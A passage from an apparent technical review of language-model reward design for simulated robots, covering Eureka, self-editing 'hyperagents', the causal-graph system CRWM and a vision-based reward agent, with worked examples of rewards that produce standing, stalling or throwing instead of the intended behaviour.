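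Weak correlation makes it unlikely that Eureka's final rewards were copies under new variable names. It is weaker evidence about individual terms, because a larger new term can mask a copied one. It also does not prove that the rewards favour different behaviour. Adding a potential-based bonus to a reward can make it almost uncorrelated with the original from step to step without changing which policies are best.

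The date argument does not apply to Meta-World, one of Text2Reward's two robot-arm benchmarks. Meta-World dates from 2020, so GPT-4's training data could have included its rewards. The waving ant is better evidence that GPT-4 was not reproducing an existing reward, because Xie and colleagues invented the task and had no expert reward for it.

The argument from dates is weaker still for the newer systems. RF-Agent and MLREF use the same two benchmarks as Eureka, but with language models released years later. Their training data could have included the human rewards, the many projects built on them, and rewards written by Eureka. Comparisons between methods that use the same model are still fair in one sense, since the model's training data is the same for each method, but they don't show how well any of the methods would do on an unfamiliar task. Gao and colleagues also modified two of the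 tasks to test this kind of generalisation, which addresses the objection more directly.

The failures reported by Cardenoso and Caarls are indirect evidence that GPT-4.1-nano was not simply recalling the simulator's original rewards. If it had memorised those rewards and reproduced them reliably, the average search should have performed as well as they did, but it did worse on all five tasks. A larger model might memorise more.

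## From walking to jumping: a reward designer tested on a new target

Eureka and similar systems train many policies on a new task before they settle on a reward for it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, asked whether a program could become a better reward designer by practising on one target, and then write a good reward for another at the first attempt. The program practised writing rewards that made a simulated robot walk, and was then tested on writing one that made the same robot raise its torso as high as possible, which requires a jump.

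### A program that edits itself

A *hyperagent* is one program with two parts. The *task agent* does the assigned task, here writing a reward function. The *meta agent* edits the program, including its own code. For reward design, both parts call the language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose parameters never change, so all improvement comes from changes to the prompts and the code around the model.

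The starting program is deliberately simple. Its task agent passes the task to the model in a single call and returns the answer. Its meta agent has a command line, a file editor and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, the parent's meta agent writes a modified copy, and the system scores the copy and adds it to the archive if it runs. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

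$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where α is the version's score, α_mid is the average of the three best scores so far, and n is the number of working copies it has already produced. If α_mid is 0.6, a version that scores 0.7 and has three working copies gets a weight of 0.18, while one that scores 0.5 and has none gets 0.27. The search therefore keeps returning to weaker versions that it has hardly explored.

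To score a version on walking, the system has it write a reward function for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and trains a policy on that reward with PPO. The score depends on how closely the trained robot follows a commanded forward speed. According to the code's documentation, hosted by Mintlify, 4,096 copies of the robot train in parallel for 101 policy updates, and a 20-second test follows. A full evaluation repeats this with six separately written rewards, but stops after three if none of them works.

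Zhang and colleagues ran five 100-iteration searches per method. Each search also trained the program to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, an unrelated job, and the choice of parents depended on the average of the walking and prediction scores. At the end of each search, the version with the best walking score received the height task. It wrote its rewards zero-shot, without training a policy and revising them.

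### Why a walking reward does not produce jumping

A velocity-tracking term does not reward raising the torso, and several common penalties directly penalise jumping. To rise 20 cm after leaving the ground, a robot must take off at about 2 m/s. At take-off, *LocoWM*'s penalty on vertical movement would therefore subtract 8 per step, more than ten times the reward for perfect forward tracking. Penalties for leaving a reference height and for abrupt joint movements reduce the reward further.

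Changing the commanded speed can't fix this, because no variable in the reward can be set to the new target. Zhang and colleagues chose the height task for this reason, since a program that had only memorised a good walking reward would fail it.

### Why rewarding height makes the robot stand still

The obvious reward for jumping is the height of the torso at each step. The test includes this as its default reward, with no other terms. Policies trained on it always stand as tall as possible and stay there.

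An invented example with ten time steps shows how this can happen:

| Behaviour | Torso height in metres | Total | Highest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing tall | 0.40 for ten steps | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| Bending the legs slightly, then standing | 0.35 for two steps, 0.40 for eight | 3.90 | 0.40 |
| Half-learned jump | 0.25 for two steps, 0.42 for four, 0.35 for four | 3.58 | 0.42 |
| Good jump | 0.25 for two steps, 0.55 for four, 0.35 for four | 4.10 | 0.55 |

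The good jump has the highest total, even though the robot loses reward while crouching before it and absorbing the landing after it. With the same crouch and landing, jumping earns more than standing only if the torso is above 0.525 m during the flight. A robot that has learned to stand therefore loses reward when it starts to bend its legs, and it still earns less than standing once it has learned to jump a little. PPO changes the policy in small steps, so it never gets from standing to the good jump.

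In the example, standing is a local optimum, which is also how Zhang and colleagues describe it. On a real robot, this depends on the strength of the legs. Suppose the robot hops repeatedly, leaving the ground at speed v with its legs fully extended, and its legs push with a constant k times its weight whenever they touch the ground. Its average height, compared with standing tall, then changes by

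$$\frac{v^2}{3g}\cdot\frac{k-2}{k-1}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the legs can push with more than twice the robot's weight, hopping has the higher average. If they can't, standing really is the best behaviour under this reward, and no better learner would find a jump. With k = 3, hops at 2 m/s raise the average height by about 7 cm, but hops at 0.2 m/s raise it by only 0.7 mm. Even for a strong robot, therefore, the first small hops earn almost nothing extra, and a slightly clumsy landing would cancel the gain.

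According to Mintlify's documentation, an episode ends when the robot tilts by more than 10 degrees, which rules out another way to raise its torso, rearing up on its hind legs.

### Adding up heights or taking the highest point

Zhang and colleagues say the default reward directly rewards the performance measure. Whether it does depends on how the test turns a whole run into one score, which they don't specify in describing the height task. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) moved the test into their own system and define the score as the maximum torso height in metres. A policy counts as jumping if it scores above 0.3494. The default reward scored 0.348 in the original experiment, just below that threshold, so the original test probably used the same measure.

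If so, the default reward adds up the height over all steps, while the performance measure takes only the highest point. In the ten-step example, the good jump beats standing by just 2.5% on the total but by 37.5% on the highest point. The half-learned jump has a lower total than standing but a higher peak. The trap therefore comes from turning "as high as possible" into a sum over time, not from the target itself.

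Rewarding the robot only for the amount by which it exceeds its previous record height would avoid the mismatch. Its undiscounted total would then equal its highest point minus its starting height, so the half-learned jump would earn 0.02 more than standing. But the robot would earn nothing while crouching, and it would have to jump by chance before the reward could help. The policy would also need the robot's record height as an input, because the reward would depend on it.

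### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues had already shown, with their hungry and thirsty agent, that the best reward for a limited learner can differ from the designer's objective. Finding the best reward for a given learner is known as the *optimal reward problem*. The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) presents it as a problem about learners with limited reasoning. Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), calls these learners bounded agents.

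The simulated worm-eating bird was limited by its lack of memory, and the Go2's learner is limited because it makes only small changes to its policy and stops after 101 updates. If height were the only reward, a learner that could compare every possible policy would choose the good jump in the ten-step example. PPO needs extra reward terms to find that jump, and Zhang and colleagues suggest rewarding intermediate behaviour, such as lowering the torso before a jump.

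Suppose the designer adds 0.2 for every step on which all four feet are off the ground. The half-learned jump now totals 4.38 and the good jump 4.90, while standing still totals 4.00. The reward therefore favours small jumps over standing still, and higher jumps over small ones. However, this bonus is not potential-based, so its size can affect which behaviour earns the most. A robot lying on its belly with its feet in the air and its torso at 0.10 m would total 3.0. If the designer raised the bonus to 0.6, lying down would total 7.0 and the good jump only 6.5.

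The survey describes several methods for finding such rewards automatically, including one that adjusts the reward along a gradient. Later work also considers when a learner should spend its computing time on improving the reward and when on planning its next action. All of these look for a reward. A hyperagent search looks for a reward designer D, a program that turns a task description x into a reward. In the notation used earlier for the reward design problem, it looks for

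$$D^{*}=\arg\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}\left[F_{\text{walk}}\bigl(\pi_{D(x_{\text{walk}})};E\bigr)\right]$$

and the test then measures the average of F_height for policies trained on D\*(x_height). The search never uses F_height, so success on the test depends on how much the two design problems have in common.

### What the searches achieved

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. In one, the meta agent from the starting program made all the edits, so the program could not improve how it made edits. In the other, each new version of the program replaced the previous one, so there was no archive. They also tested the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), an earlier self-improving system whose fixed instructions for making changes were written for coding tasks. Finally, they tested DGM-custom, a version of DGM whose instructions they had adapted by hand to the new tasks.

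| Reward designer | Median score on the height task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.060 | not given |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.090 |
| Without an archive | 0.116 | 0.0 to 0.348 |
| With a fixed meta agent | 0.213 | 0.180 to 0.348 |
| Default reward (height alone) | 0.348 | not given |
| DGM-custom | 0.348 | 0.305 to 0.385 |
| Full system | 0.372 | 0.355 to 0.436 |

The full system did significantly better than the original DGM and both reduced versions (p < 0.05). Its lead over DGM-custom was not significant. Zhang and colleagues report that the full system almost always produced designers whose rewards led to jumping, while DGM-custom's designers often kept producing rewards that led only to standing tall.

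Each 95% interval runs from the result of the worst search to that of the best. Zhang and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing five results, with replacement, from the five searches and taking the median. The lowest of the five searches' results is the median in about 6% of these draws, and the highest is the median in another 6%. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it includes both. The individual results that Zhang and colleagues list for a related experiment follow this pattern exactly.

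All five full searches therefore scored above 0.348, the score for standing tall, and no search with either reduced version did. This separation is stronger evidence than the reported p-values. The test that Zhang and colleagues used cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs of results, so if they applied it to the five searches, their p < 0.05 must come from a one-sided test. The full searches' scores overlap with those of DGM-custom, and five searches are too few to detect a modest difference.

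Most of the improvement did not involve jumping. The starting program scored 0.060 because its rewards usually trained useless policies or failed to run, often because they used variables that did not exist. Going from 0.060 to 0.348 requires only a valid reward that makes the robot stand up, and accounts for 92% of the full system's gain. Standing cannot explain the remaining 0.024, or 2.4 cm if the score is in metres.

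Each search's score is an average over several rewards, so a score only 2.4 cm above standing height can include much higher jumps. An average of 0.372 m could come from six small jumps, from four robots that stand at 0.348 m and two that reach 0.42 m, or from five that reach 0.446 m and one reward that fails to run. A designer whose rewards produce higher jumps can therefore get the same score as one that makes fewer programming errors.

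The second job, paper reviewing, may also have put the reduced versions at a disadvantage. If a program failed the initial check for paper reviewing, the system skipped its remaining tests in both jobs and counted them as zero. A program whose first three walking rewards scored 0.8 would have a recorded walking score of 0.4. Both reduced versions had a median of 0.0 on paper reviewing, where the starting program failed because it did not give its answers in the required format. Some good reward designers may have been passed over in the search because they failed at paper reviewing, so the comparison does not isolate skill at designing rewards.

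### The stored advice about walking

During the searches, the programs' prompts built up written knowledge about reward design. In the search that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, the breakthrough came in generation 8, when the meta agent added a list of the variables that a reward may use, which ended the errors from invented variables. Generations 12 and 13 added stricter rules, code examples and typical weights.

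Part of the best reward designer's printed prompt is useful for any target, such as the variable list and a warning that joint torques are unavailable. The rest is about walking, and recommends tracking forward velocity as the main term and penalising tilt, fast joint movements, sudden changes of action and any departure from a torso height of typically 0.32 m. On the height task, this last penalty would hold the torso nearly 3 cm below the height the robot reaches by standing tall.

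It is doubtful whether the program used this advice on the height task. In the printed code, the program uses the walking prompt only for tasks labelled "genesis_go2walking", and Mintlify's documentation lists a separate label for hopping, "genesis_go2hop". If the height task ran under the hopping label, the program would have skipped the walking prompt, including the variable list, and used its general instructions, which tell the model to analyse the task, break it into steps and answer in a fixed format.

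That would explain why the advice to stay near 0.32 m did no harm. But it would also mean that the improvement came from the general instructions, more reliable handling of the model's answers and what Claude already knew about jumping, rather than from the knowledge gathered about the simulator.

If the height task ran under the walking label with a new description, the list of variables could have prevented errors, but Claude must have ignored much of the design advice. Here too, the idea of jumping did not come from the stored advice about walking.

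The separate label makes the first explanation more likely, but it is not conclusive because Zhang and colleagues print only parts of the code changes, and the documentation may describe a different version of the program. They have released their logs, including the prompts, so other researchers can check which instructions the model received. A more direct test would be to run the same program on the height task with and without the stored advice.

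The task's inputs may also have helped. The walking prompt has a place for a default reward, and the general prompt includes every input that comes with the task. If those inputs included the default height reward, a program could score 0.348 by copying it. But having the default in the prompt would not have been enough on its own, because the starting program also included every input and scored only 0.060.

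### The same test with obstacles during practice

Iacob and colleagues repeated the test with a different search method and a different language model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. They compared a search that used only the ordinary walking task with one that also used walking tasks with an obstacle. The obstacle was two slabs that met in a corner 2 m in front of the robot. This second search started with slabs 0.5 m wide and later added 1 m ones. The robot had no sensors for detecting the slabs, so it had to react when it stopped making progress.

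Each kind of search ran five times, and the best designer from each run wrote six rewards for the height task:

| Practice task | Average score | Standard deviation | Searches that produced a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking only | 0.306 | 0.128 | 3 of 5 |
| Walking, then obstacles | 0.365 | 0.053 | 5 of 5 |

Iacob and colleagues conclude that the obstacles improved generalisation from walking to jumping. Practising on several tasks may have produced designers that relied less on one formula for walking. The obstacles did not teach jumping directly, because the slabs were 0.8 m high, more than twice the height of the standing robot's torso, and the robot could not have hopped over them.

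The difference may also come largely from programming errors. A reward that fails to load scores 0, which lowers the average far more than a reward that leaves the robot standing. If 4 of the 30 rewards in the walking-only group had failed and the others had averaged 0.353, the average would have been 0.306 with a standard deviation of at least 0.12, close to the reported figures. In the obstacle group, even one zero would have pushed the standard deviation above the reported 0.053, so all 30 rewards must have worked. Among rewards that worked, the two groups may have differed by only about a centimetre.

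The number of searches with a jump is a better measure of whether designers escaped the local optimum, but the sample is small. Only two of the ten searches produced no jump, and there would have been a 2 in 9 chance of both being in the walking-only group even if the obstacles had made no difference.

Even so, designers trained only on walking produced a jump in three of five searches in the repetition, which used a different language model and did not include paper reviewing as a second job. The original finding therefore does not depend entirely on Claude or on the combination of jobs.

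### What one new target can show about general skill

Running more searches makes the result for the height task more precise but does not add targets. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they used one robot and two tasks. Walking and jumping shared the same body, simulator, variables and learning algorithm, so a program could do better on both by learning to write valid code for that simulator. That skill is useful for a reward designer, but much narrower than knowing which behaviour a new reward will produce.

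The height task requires more than the obvious reward, because a valid reward for height alone leads only to standing. But a designer could pass this test by adding a bonus for upward speed to every reward, and might then do badly at crawling or standing still. To detect this, researchers would need several test targets that require different extra terms, including some where the obvious reward already works and extra terms would do harm.

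As with Eureka, the language model's training data may also have included suitable rewards, since jumping robots are common in robotics research. One could test how much of the final score depends on the search by giving the starting program a correct list of variables and a reliable answer format, but no experience with walking. The version with a fixed meta agent is not an adequate test of this, because it often failed to write working rewards.

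Zhang and colleagues provide broader evidence that the meta agent's ability transfers. They took hyperagents that had practised on paper reviewing and reward design, and used them to develop programs for grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Median accuracy rose from 0 to 0.63 within 50 iterations. The gain was 0.62 when they transferred only the meta agent and 0.10 when they transferred only the task agent, so the ability to improve a program carried over to a very different job, but the finished task agent was of little use there. Part of the gain again came from learning the required answer format, because the starting grader scored 0 for not following it.

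This makes it plausible that a hyperagent could adapt to a new robot or target if it had time to practise on it. It is weaker evidence about whether the hyperagent can write a good reward at the first attempt, which the height task measures. The documentation lists a third task for the Go2, walking backwards, which would be an easy second test. Rewarding upward speed would not help there, and a designer that copied its forward-walking reward would send the robot the wrong way.

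## Learning which reward terms matter from earlier hand tasks

The Causal Reward World Model (CRWM), a 2026 system, carries experience to a new task in a graph of cause and effect, whereas a hyperagent carries it in its code and prompts. The graph records which reward terms influenced success on earlier tasks, and a language model receives it before writing a reward for a new one. CRWM's developers worked mainly with 20 simulated tasks for a pair of human-like hands, such as pouring from a kettle or throwing an object from one hand to the other. Ma and colleagues had used the same tasks to test Eureka.

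### Sensible terms that fail

One failure that motivated the graph involved a reward for opening a pair of scissors. The hands learned to hold the scissors slightly open, which earned a high reward without completing the task. As a hypothetical example, suppose the reward is tanh(10θ), where θ is the opening angle in radians. The reward is 0.96 at 0.2 radians, and opening the scissors to 1 radian adds less than 0.04. Even a small penalty on effort could then mean that holding them slightly open earns the most reward.

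The other failure came from a task where both hands had to lift a pot. The reward included a term for lifting speed, and both reward and success stayed near zero throughout training. The task counts as solved when the pot is within 5 cm of a target position. A pot that stays there has no lifting speed, so the term doesn't reward success. Before the hands have a firm grip, they can produce upward speed mainly by knocking the pot.

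The two tasks also differ in whether the learner needs reward terms beyond the success test. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), policies trained with the success test as the only reward succeeded 99% of the time with the scissors and never with the pot. The pot task therefore needs some extra terms. The scissors task doesn't, and extra terms can do harm there, since Eureka's rewards reached only 69% success after 44 training runs.

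A speed term may also be useful. Yang and colleagues developed URDP, an iterative system in which a language model chooses the reward terms and a numerical optimiser tunes their weights. In one example, where a hand had to turn an object to a target orientation, a revision that added a term for rotation speed raised the score from 0.93 to 1.58, where 1 is the score of the human-written reward. The revision also changed other terms, so the speed term may not account for all of the improvement.

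The CRWM paper reports how often both kinds of failure occurred across the 20 hand tasks. Learning collapsed with 21.2% of Eureka's reward functions and 12.6% of URDP's. Another 10.4% of Eureka's and 4.7% of URDP's led to high reward but little success.

### Changing the weights to find causes

Whereas MLREF looks for correlations between a term and the task score, CRWM's developers changed the weights themselves and observed the effect on the score. They used about 140 reward functions for 14 hand tasks, gave each one 30 different sets of weights, and trained a policy on every version. A published sample includes these results:

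| Weight on holding | Weight on grasping | Weight on rotation | Weight on position | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.207 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.188 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.420 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.463 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.382 |

Raising the weight on grasping from 0.15 to 0.50 more than doubled the score, while raising the weight on holding made little difference. The weight on position worked best at a middle value, and a single effect size would not show this. The smaller differences may be due to chance in training.

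A pre-trained model called LimiX then estimates a first version of the graph from these results. To combine the tasks in one graph, the developers gave equivalent quantities the same name. For example, the positions of the pot and the scissors both became "object position".

### Correcting the graph with recorded movements

A final score doesn't show what happened during a run. In a task where the hands had to catch a ball, the first graph wrongly included the ball's velocity. It also lacked a link for a penalty on hard impacts, which matters only when the ball touches a hand.

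The next stage therefore corrects the graph with step-by-step recordings. It looks for a graph M that predicts each recorded state from the previous one, contains no circular chains of effects, and stays close to the first graph, M₀, where that graph showed strong effects:

$$\min_{M,\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert s_t-\tilde M_\theta(s_{t-1})\,s_{t-1}\rVert^2\right]+\lambda\,h(M)+\gamma\,\lVert C\odot(M-M_0)\rVert^2$$

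M̃ is the graph after a neural network with parameters θ adjusts the strength of each link to the current state, so that a link can matter more during contact. The function h is zero when the graph has no loops. C contains a confidence value for each link, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and λ and γ weight the last two parts.

The confidence in a link is the size of its estimated effect divided by the largest effect in the graph. A link missing from M₀ has zero confidence, so the recordings can add it freely. But a large estimated effect can still be uncertain. If a few lucky training runs make a term look powerful, its link gets high confidence, and the error becomes one of the hardest for the recordings to correct.

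Good predictions are also weak evidence that the links are right, because the network that adjusts the links' strengths has access to the whole previous state. For example, if an object's position is 0.30 and the only link to it comes from grasp force, which is 2, the network can set that link's strength to 0.15 and predict the position exactly, even if grasp force has no effect on it. The ban on loops makes this more likely because it rules out a link from a quantity to itself, and an object's previous position is usually the best guide to its next one.

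The developers also offer a proof that a graph with fixed strengths predicts less well than one with adjustable strengths. The proof assumes that the adjustments are statistically independent of the state, but the network calculates them from the state. Both can be true only if the adjustments never change, and in that case the proof shows no advantage for adjustable strengths. The support for this part of the method therefore comes from experiments.

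### From the graph to a reward

A program first sorts the graph's links into a strong group and a weak group and discards the weak ones. It then lists each strong link as text for the language model, with its source, target and effect size. The prompt instructs the model to give zero weight to any term that has no chain of links to the task score. From the other terms, the model chooses those that suit the new task and uses the effect sizes as a guide to their weights.

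All tasks share one score node in the graph, so the graph can show that a quantity mattered in some task, but the language model still has to determine whether it matters for this one. The sorting step also always creates a weak group, so it can discard real but modest effects.

Restricting the model to known terms can also exclude useful new ones. Yang and colleagues examined terms that appeared in very few of the candidate rewards a language model wrote for a task. Many were absent from the human-written rewards, and removing them reduced performance by 19%, 83% and 51% in three examples. CRWM can recombine terms from its shared pool, but its developers acknowledge that it cannot handle quantities outside the pool, such as those needed for fluids or soft objects.

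### Results on six unseen tasks

The developers built the graph from 14 of the hand tasks and tested it on the other six. The language model wrote 16 candidate rewards for each new task, both with the graph and with plain prompting. With plain prompting, success rates were near zero on hard tasks such as lifting the pot and pouring from the kettle. With the graph, the success rate was 0.87 for the pot and 0.92 for throwing two objects between the hands at once, and it averaged 0.85 over all six tasks.

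This comparison is also some evidence that the language model wasn't just reproducing memorised rewards. The model, a version of DeepSeek-V3, is recent enough to have been trained on published rewards for this benchmark, but if it had only been reproducing them, plain prompting should have worked too.

For four of the unseen tasks, the earlier experiments by Yang and colleagues provide success rates and the number of training runs behind them:

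| Task | Human-written reward | Eureka (runs) | URDP (runs) | CRWM (16 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring from a kettle | 0.02 | 0.89 (72) | 0.89 (78) | 0.88 |
| Throwing between side-by-side hands | 0.37 | 0.66 (83) | 0.67 (54) | 0.65 |
| Throwing two objects at once | 0.87 | 0.90 (74) | 0.93 (57) | 0.92 |
| Lifting a pot | 0.37 | 0.89 (86) | 0.89 (78) | 0.87 |

The experiments used different versions of DeepSeek-V3, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little. CRWM roughly matched both iterative methods with far fewer runs on the new task. CRWM's developers report a larger advantage over Eureka, which did worse in their tests than in those of Yang and colleagues.

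The unseen tasks share some features with the 14 used to build the graph. All 20 tasks use the same type of hand and the same simulator. Five of the 20 involve throwing an object from one hand to the other, and at least one of those five must have been among the 14.

### Removing parts of the method

The developers repeated the test with altered versions of CRWM:

| Version | Average success rate |
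|---|---|
| Full method | 0.85 |
| No first graph, only recordings | 0.36 |
| Link strengths that do not depend on the state | 0.35 |
| First graph as a rigid limit | 0.38 |
| Graph guessed by the language model | 0.09 |

The guessed graph is the most informative comparison, because the language model received the same instructions for using it. Those instructions forbid any term that the graph does not connect to the score. A wrong graph can therefore remove a term that the policy needs, and the success rate may fall to zero. This may also be why the method's success rate falls by more than half when any one of the first three parts changes. Allowing loops reduced success less, from 0.92 to 0.82 when the hands threw two objects.

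Replacing LimiX with another pre-trained model for finding causes, AVICI, made almost no difference. Two other language models also gave similar results.

These tests show that the graph contains useful information from the earlier tasks, but not that the information has to take the form of causes. A stronger test would give the language model the best of the 140 earlier rewards as examples, as Text2Reward does with its library. If that worked as well as the graph, the benefit would come from experience with similar tasks rather than from identifying causes.

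### Robot arms and a physical robot

The developers next built a graph from all 20 hand tasks and used it for robot arms in a different simulator. The success rates were 0.64 for picking up a cube, 0.89 for opening a cabinet door and 0.80 for turning a tap. They had chosen tasks whose important quantities were already in the pool. The language model left out terms that needed something the arm lacked, such as fingers.

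The graph can save fewer training runs on these tasks. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, URDP reached 0.89 on the cube after 20 training runs, 0.87 on the door after 31 and 0.80 on the tap after 34. CRWM used 16 candidates per task, which saved only 4 to 18 runs compared with URDP, and its result on the cube was clearly worse than URDP's.

The tests on a physical robot did not involve any learning. People remotely controlled a wheeled robot with arms, the CASBOT W1, as it picked up a cube, lifted a pot and opened scissors. For each task, the developers recorded 25 successful and 25 failed attempts and calculated the average reward per step for each attempt. They then checked how often a success earned more than a failure across all 625 possible pairs:

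| Task | Plain prompting | CRWM |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 62.5% | 99.6% |
| Lifting a pot | 47.9% | 95.3% |
| Opening scissors | 51.3% | 94.5% |

A random guess would be right half the time, so plain prompting was of little use for the pot and the scissors. CRWM's rewards were much better at recognising success. But the test used failures by humans who weren't trying to maximise reward, while training pushes a policy towards whatever behaviour earns the most. If none of the 25 failures involved holding the scissors slightly open, a reward could pass this test and still favour that behaviour.

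### Where the training happens

CRWM's rewards are zero-shot in the same sense as those from Eureka's first round. The language model writes all 16 candidates before anyone trains a policy on the new task, but finding the best one still takes up to 16 training runs. The developers count only later rounds of revision, so they report zero for CRWM however many candidates they evaluate. A designer with only enough compute for one training run would need to know how often a single candidate succeeds, which may be much less often than the best of 16 does.

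Most of the training takes place beforehand. Building the graph for the main test required 4,200 training runs, one for each of 30 versions of the 140 reward functions. The developers ran 80 at a time on eight Nvidia A800 graphics processors. Each batch took about an hour, and they estimate 50 batches in total. If producing the 140 reward functions also involved training policies, those runs would be in addition to the 4,200.

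A round of search also takes about an hour on the same eight processors. In the developers' tests, Eureka needed four rounds of revision per task and URDP needed between one and four, so CRWM saves at most four hours on each new task. Saving four hours per task makes up for the 50 hours of preparation after 13 new tasks, but if the alternative needs only one round per task, that takes 50 tasks.

Counting training runs gives a less favourable answer. A round of search trains only about 16 policies, while a batch during preparation trained 80 in the same time, so the search was probably leaving much of the hardware idle. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, Eureka used an average of 80 runs per hand task and URDP 58. After subtracting CRWM's 16, the comparison is:

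| Alternative | Saved per new task | New tasks needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four rounds of revision | 4 hours | 13 |
| One round of revision | 1 hour | 50 |
| Eureka, counted in runs | 64 runs | 66 |
| URDP, counted in runs | 42 runs | 101 |

By any of these measures, the six unseen tasks were too few to make up for the preparation. They would have saved at most 24 hours of search. Fewer new tasks are needed if the designer also wants policies for the 14 earlier tasks and the preparation produces good ones. Eureka would have used about 1,120 runs on those earlier tasks, and subtracting these from the 4,200 lowers the number of new tasks needed from 66 to 49.

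Preparation would take less computation with fewer sets of weights, but success rates fell when the developers reduced the number from 30 to 20 or 10. The clearest practical benefit is that, once the graph exists, a designer can have results for a new task in about one hour, compared with five hours for Eureka's initial round and four revisions.

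## A humanoid that throws the package it should push

Eureka, RF-Agent and MLREF select rewards by a task score, so they treat two behaviours with the same score as equally good. Lee and colleagues show what this can miss in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot. They wanted the robot to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a goal. Under rewards written by Eureka, the robot threw the package there instead, and the benchmark counted 95% of its attempts as successes. (In one place they write that the benchmark's human-written reward also reached the goal by such means, but its success rate in their results is zero.)

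### What the success test leaves out

The printed test checks only whether the package is within 10 cm of the goal horizontally, and the episode ends as soon as it is. The package can still be moving or in the air, and the robot can be anywhere. Throwing is also easy, because the package is an 80 cm cube that weighs only about 2.6 kg and starts about 2 m from the goal.

The success bonus can also favour throwing. Eureka's prompts and those of Lee and colleagues' own system both call for a large one-time bonus. One printed reward function for the package task gives a bonus of 8, plus up to 1.1 per step for things like standing upright, being behind the package and having it close to the goal. With the discount factor of 0.98 used in these experiments, receiving 8 now is worth as much as 0.16 at every step for ever. A robot earning less than 0.16 per step therefore gains by finishing sooner,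 and throwing is a fast way to finish.

A robot that earns more than 0.16 per step gains by delaying the finish. For example, standing behind the package and keeping it still 15 cm from the goal earns at least 0.28 per step under the printed reward, or about 14 in total, which is more than the bonus.

### Why the statistics did not reveal the throw

In this comparison, Eureka's language model received the success rate and the mean, minimum and maximum of each reward term. The 95% success rate did not indicate a problem. The other statistics cover only quantities already in the reward, so they give no information about contact if the reward has no term for it.

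Even a contact term can fail to distinguish pushing from throwing. Suppose each hand gets a score that is 1 at the centre of the package's rear face and falls with distance, and the reward uses the average of the two hands. This average is about 0.5 when both hands rest 14 cm from the centre, and also when one hand is at the centre and the other is nowhere near the package. A robot that holds both hands at the centre for half the episode and then throws the package has the same mean over the episode. Its maximum would be 1, which looks like firmer contact than in the other two cases.

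### Filming the robot and rewriting the reward

Lee and colleagues' system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), adds a vision-language model, a model that takes both images and text as input. It works as follows:

1. GPT-5 receives the instruction, an image of the scene and the simulator's code, and splits the instruction into subtasks. The package task has seven.
2. It writes eight candidate rewards, with terms that correspond to the subtasks.
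3. The system trains a policy on each candidate and films three attempts by each policy.
4. GPT-5 examines frames from each film together with the values of the reward terms at each step. It gives every subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score in words.
5. The system keeps the candidate with the highest average score. GPT-5 may reword one subtask, and then writes new versions of the reward to correct the failures it found.

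A search has five rounds. For one humanoid task, this took 240 to 360 hours of computation on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

In Lee and colleagues' printed example, the robot crouched, leaned its upper body against the package and pushed it rather than throwing it. GPT-5 gave a score of 0.5 for the subtask of placing both hands on the rear face. It then reworded the subtask to require both palms flat on that face in continuous contact, and changed the reward to match.

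Let s_L and s_R be the scores for the left and right hands. Each is roughly exp(−5d), where d is the hand's distance in metres from the centre of the rear face. If v is the package's speed towards the goal and D its distance from the goal, the revised terms are

$$b=\min(s_L,s_R),\qquad R_{\text{forward}}=\left(1-e^{-\max(v,0)}\right)b,\qquad R_{\text{progress}}=e^{-D}\,b$$

The factor b is new. Because it takes the lower of the two scores, one well-placed hand cannot make up for the other. Some invented cases show the effect on the reward for forward motion:

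| Behaviour | Package speed | Hand scores | Without b | With b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing with both hands, each 20 cm from the centre | 0.4 m/s | 0.36 and 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Pushing with the torso, one hand on the package | 0.4 m/s | 0.36 and 0.018 | 0.33 | 0.006 |
| Throwing, with the hands already 1 m behind | 3 m/s | 0.007 and 0.007 | 0.95 | 0.006 |

Without b, throwing the package earns nearly three times as much reward per step as pushing it carefully, but with b it earns about a twentieth as much.

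The hand scores depend on how close each hand is to the centre of the face, whether or not it touches the face. A hand hovering 5 cm behind the centre scores 0.77, while a palm pressed against the face 20 cm to one side scores 0.36. The reward therefore draws both hands towards the same point. The revision notes also don't mention the success bonus, which a throw could still earn.

GPT-5 may also have missed a second problem in the same film. The robot brought the package close to the goal, stopped, and stayed pressed against the package for almost 200 steps until time ran out. GPT-5 attributed this to imprecise placement. But if the bonus was small compared with the other rewards, as in the printed example, stopping short earned the robot more reward. The reward terms in GPT-5's analysis have different names from those in the printed reward, so this policy was probably trained on another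 candidate, and the size of its bonus is unknown.

A robot arm stalled in a similar way when it had to plug in a charger. It carried the charger to the socket and hovered there, because the rewards for position and angle had almost levelled off. GPT-5 added a term proportional to exp(−d/0.01), where d is the remaining distance in metres. This factor is only 0.007 at 5 cm but 0.61 at 5 mm, so covering the last centimetre now raised the reward sharply.

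### Success and alignment with the instruction

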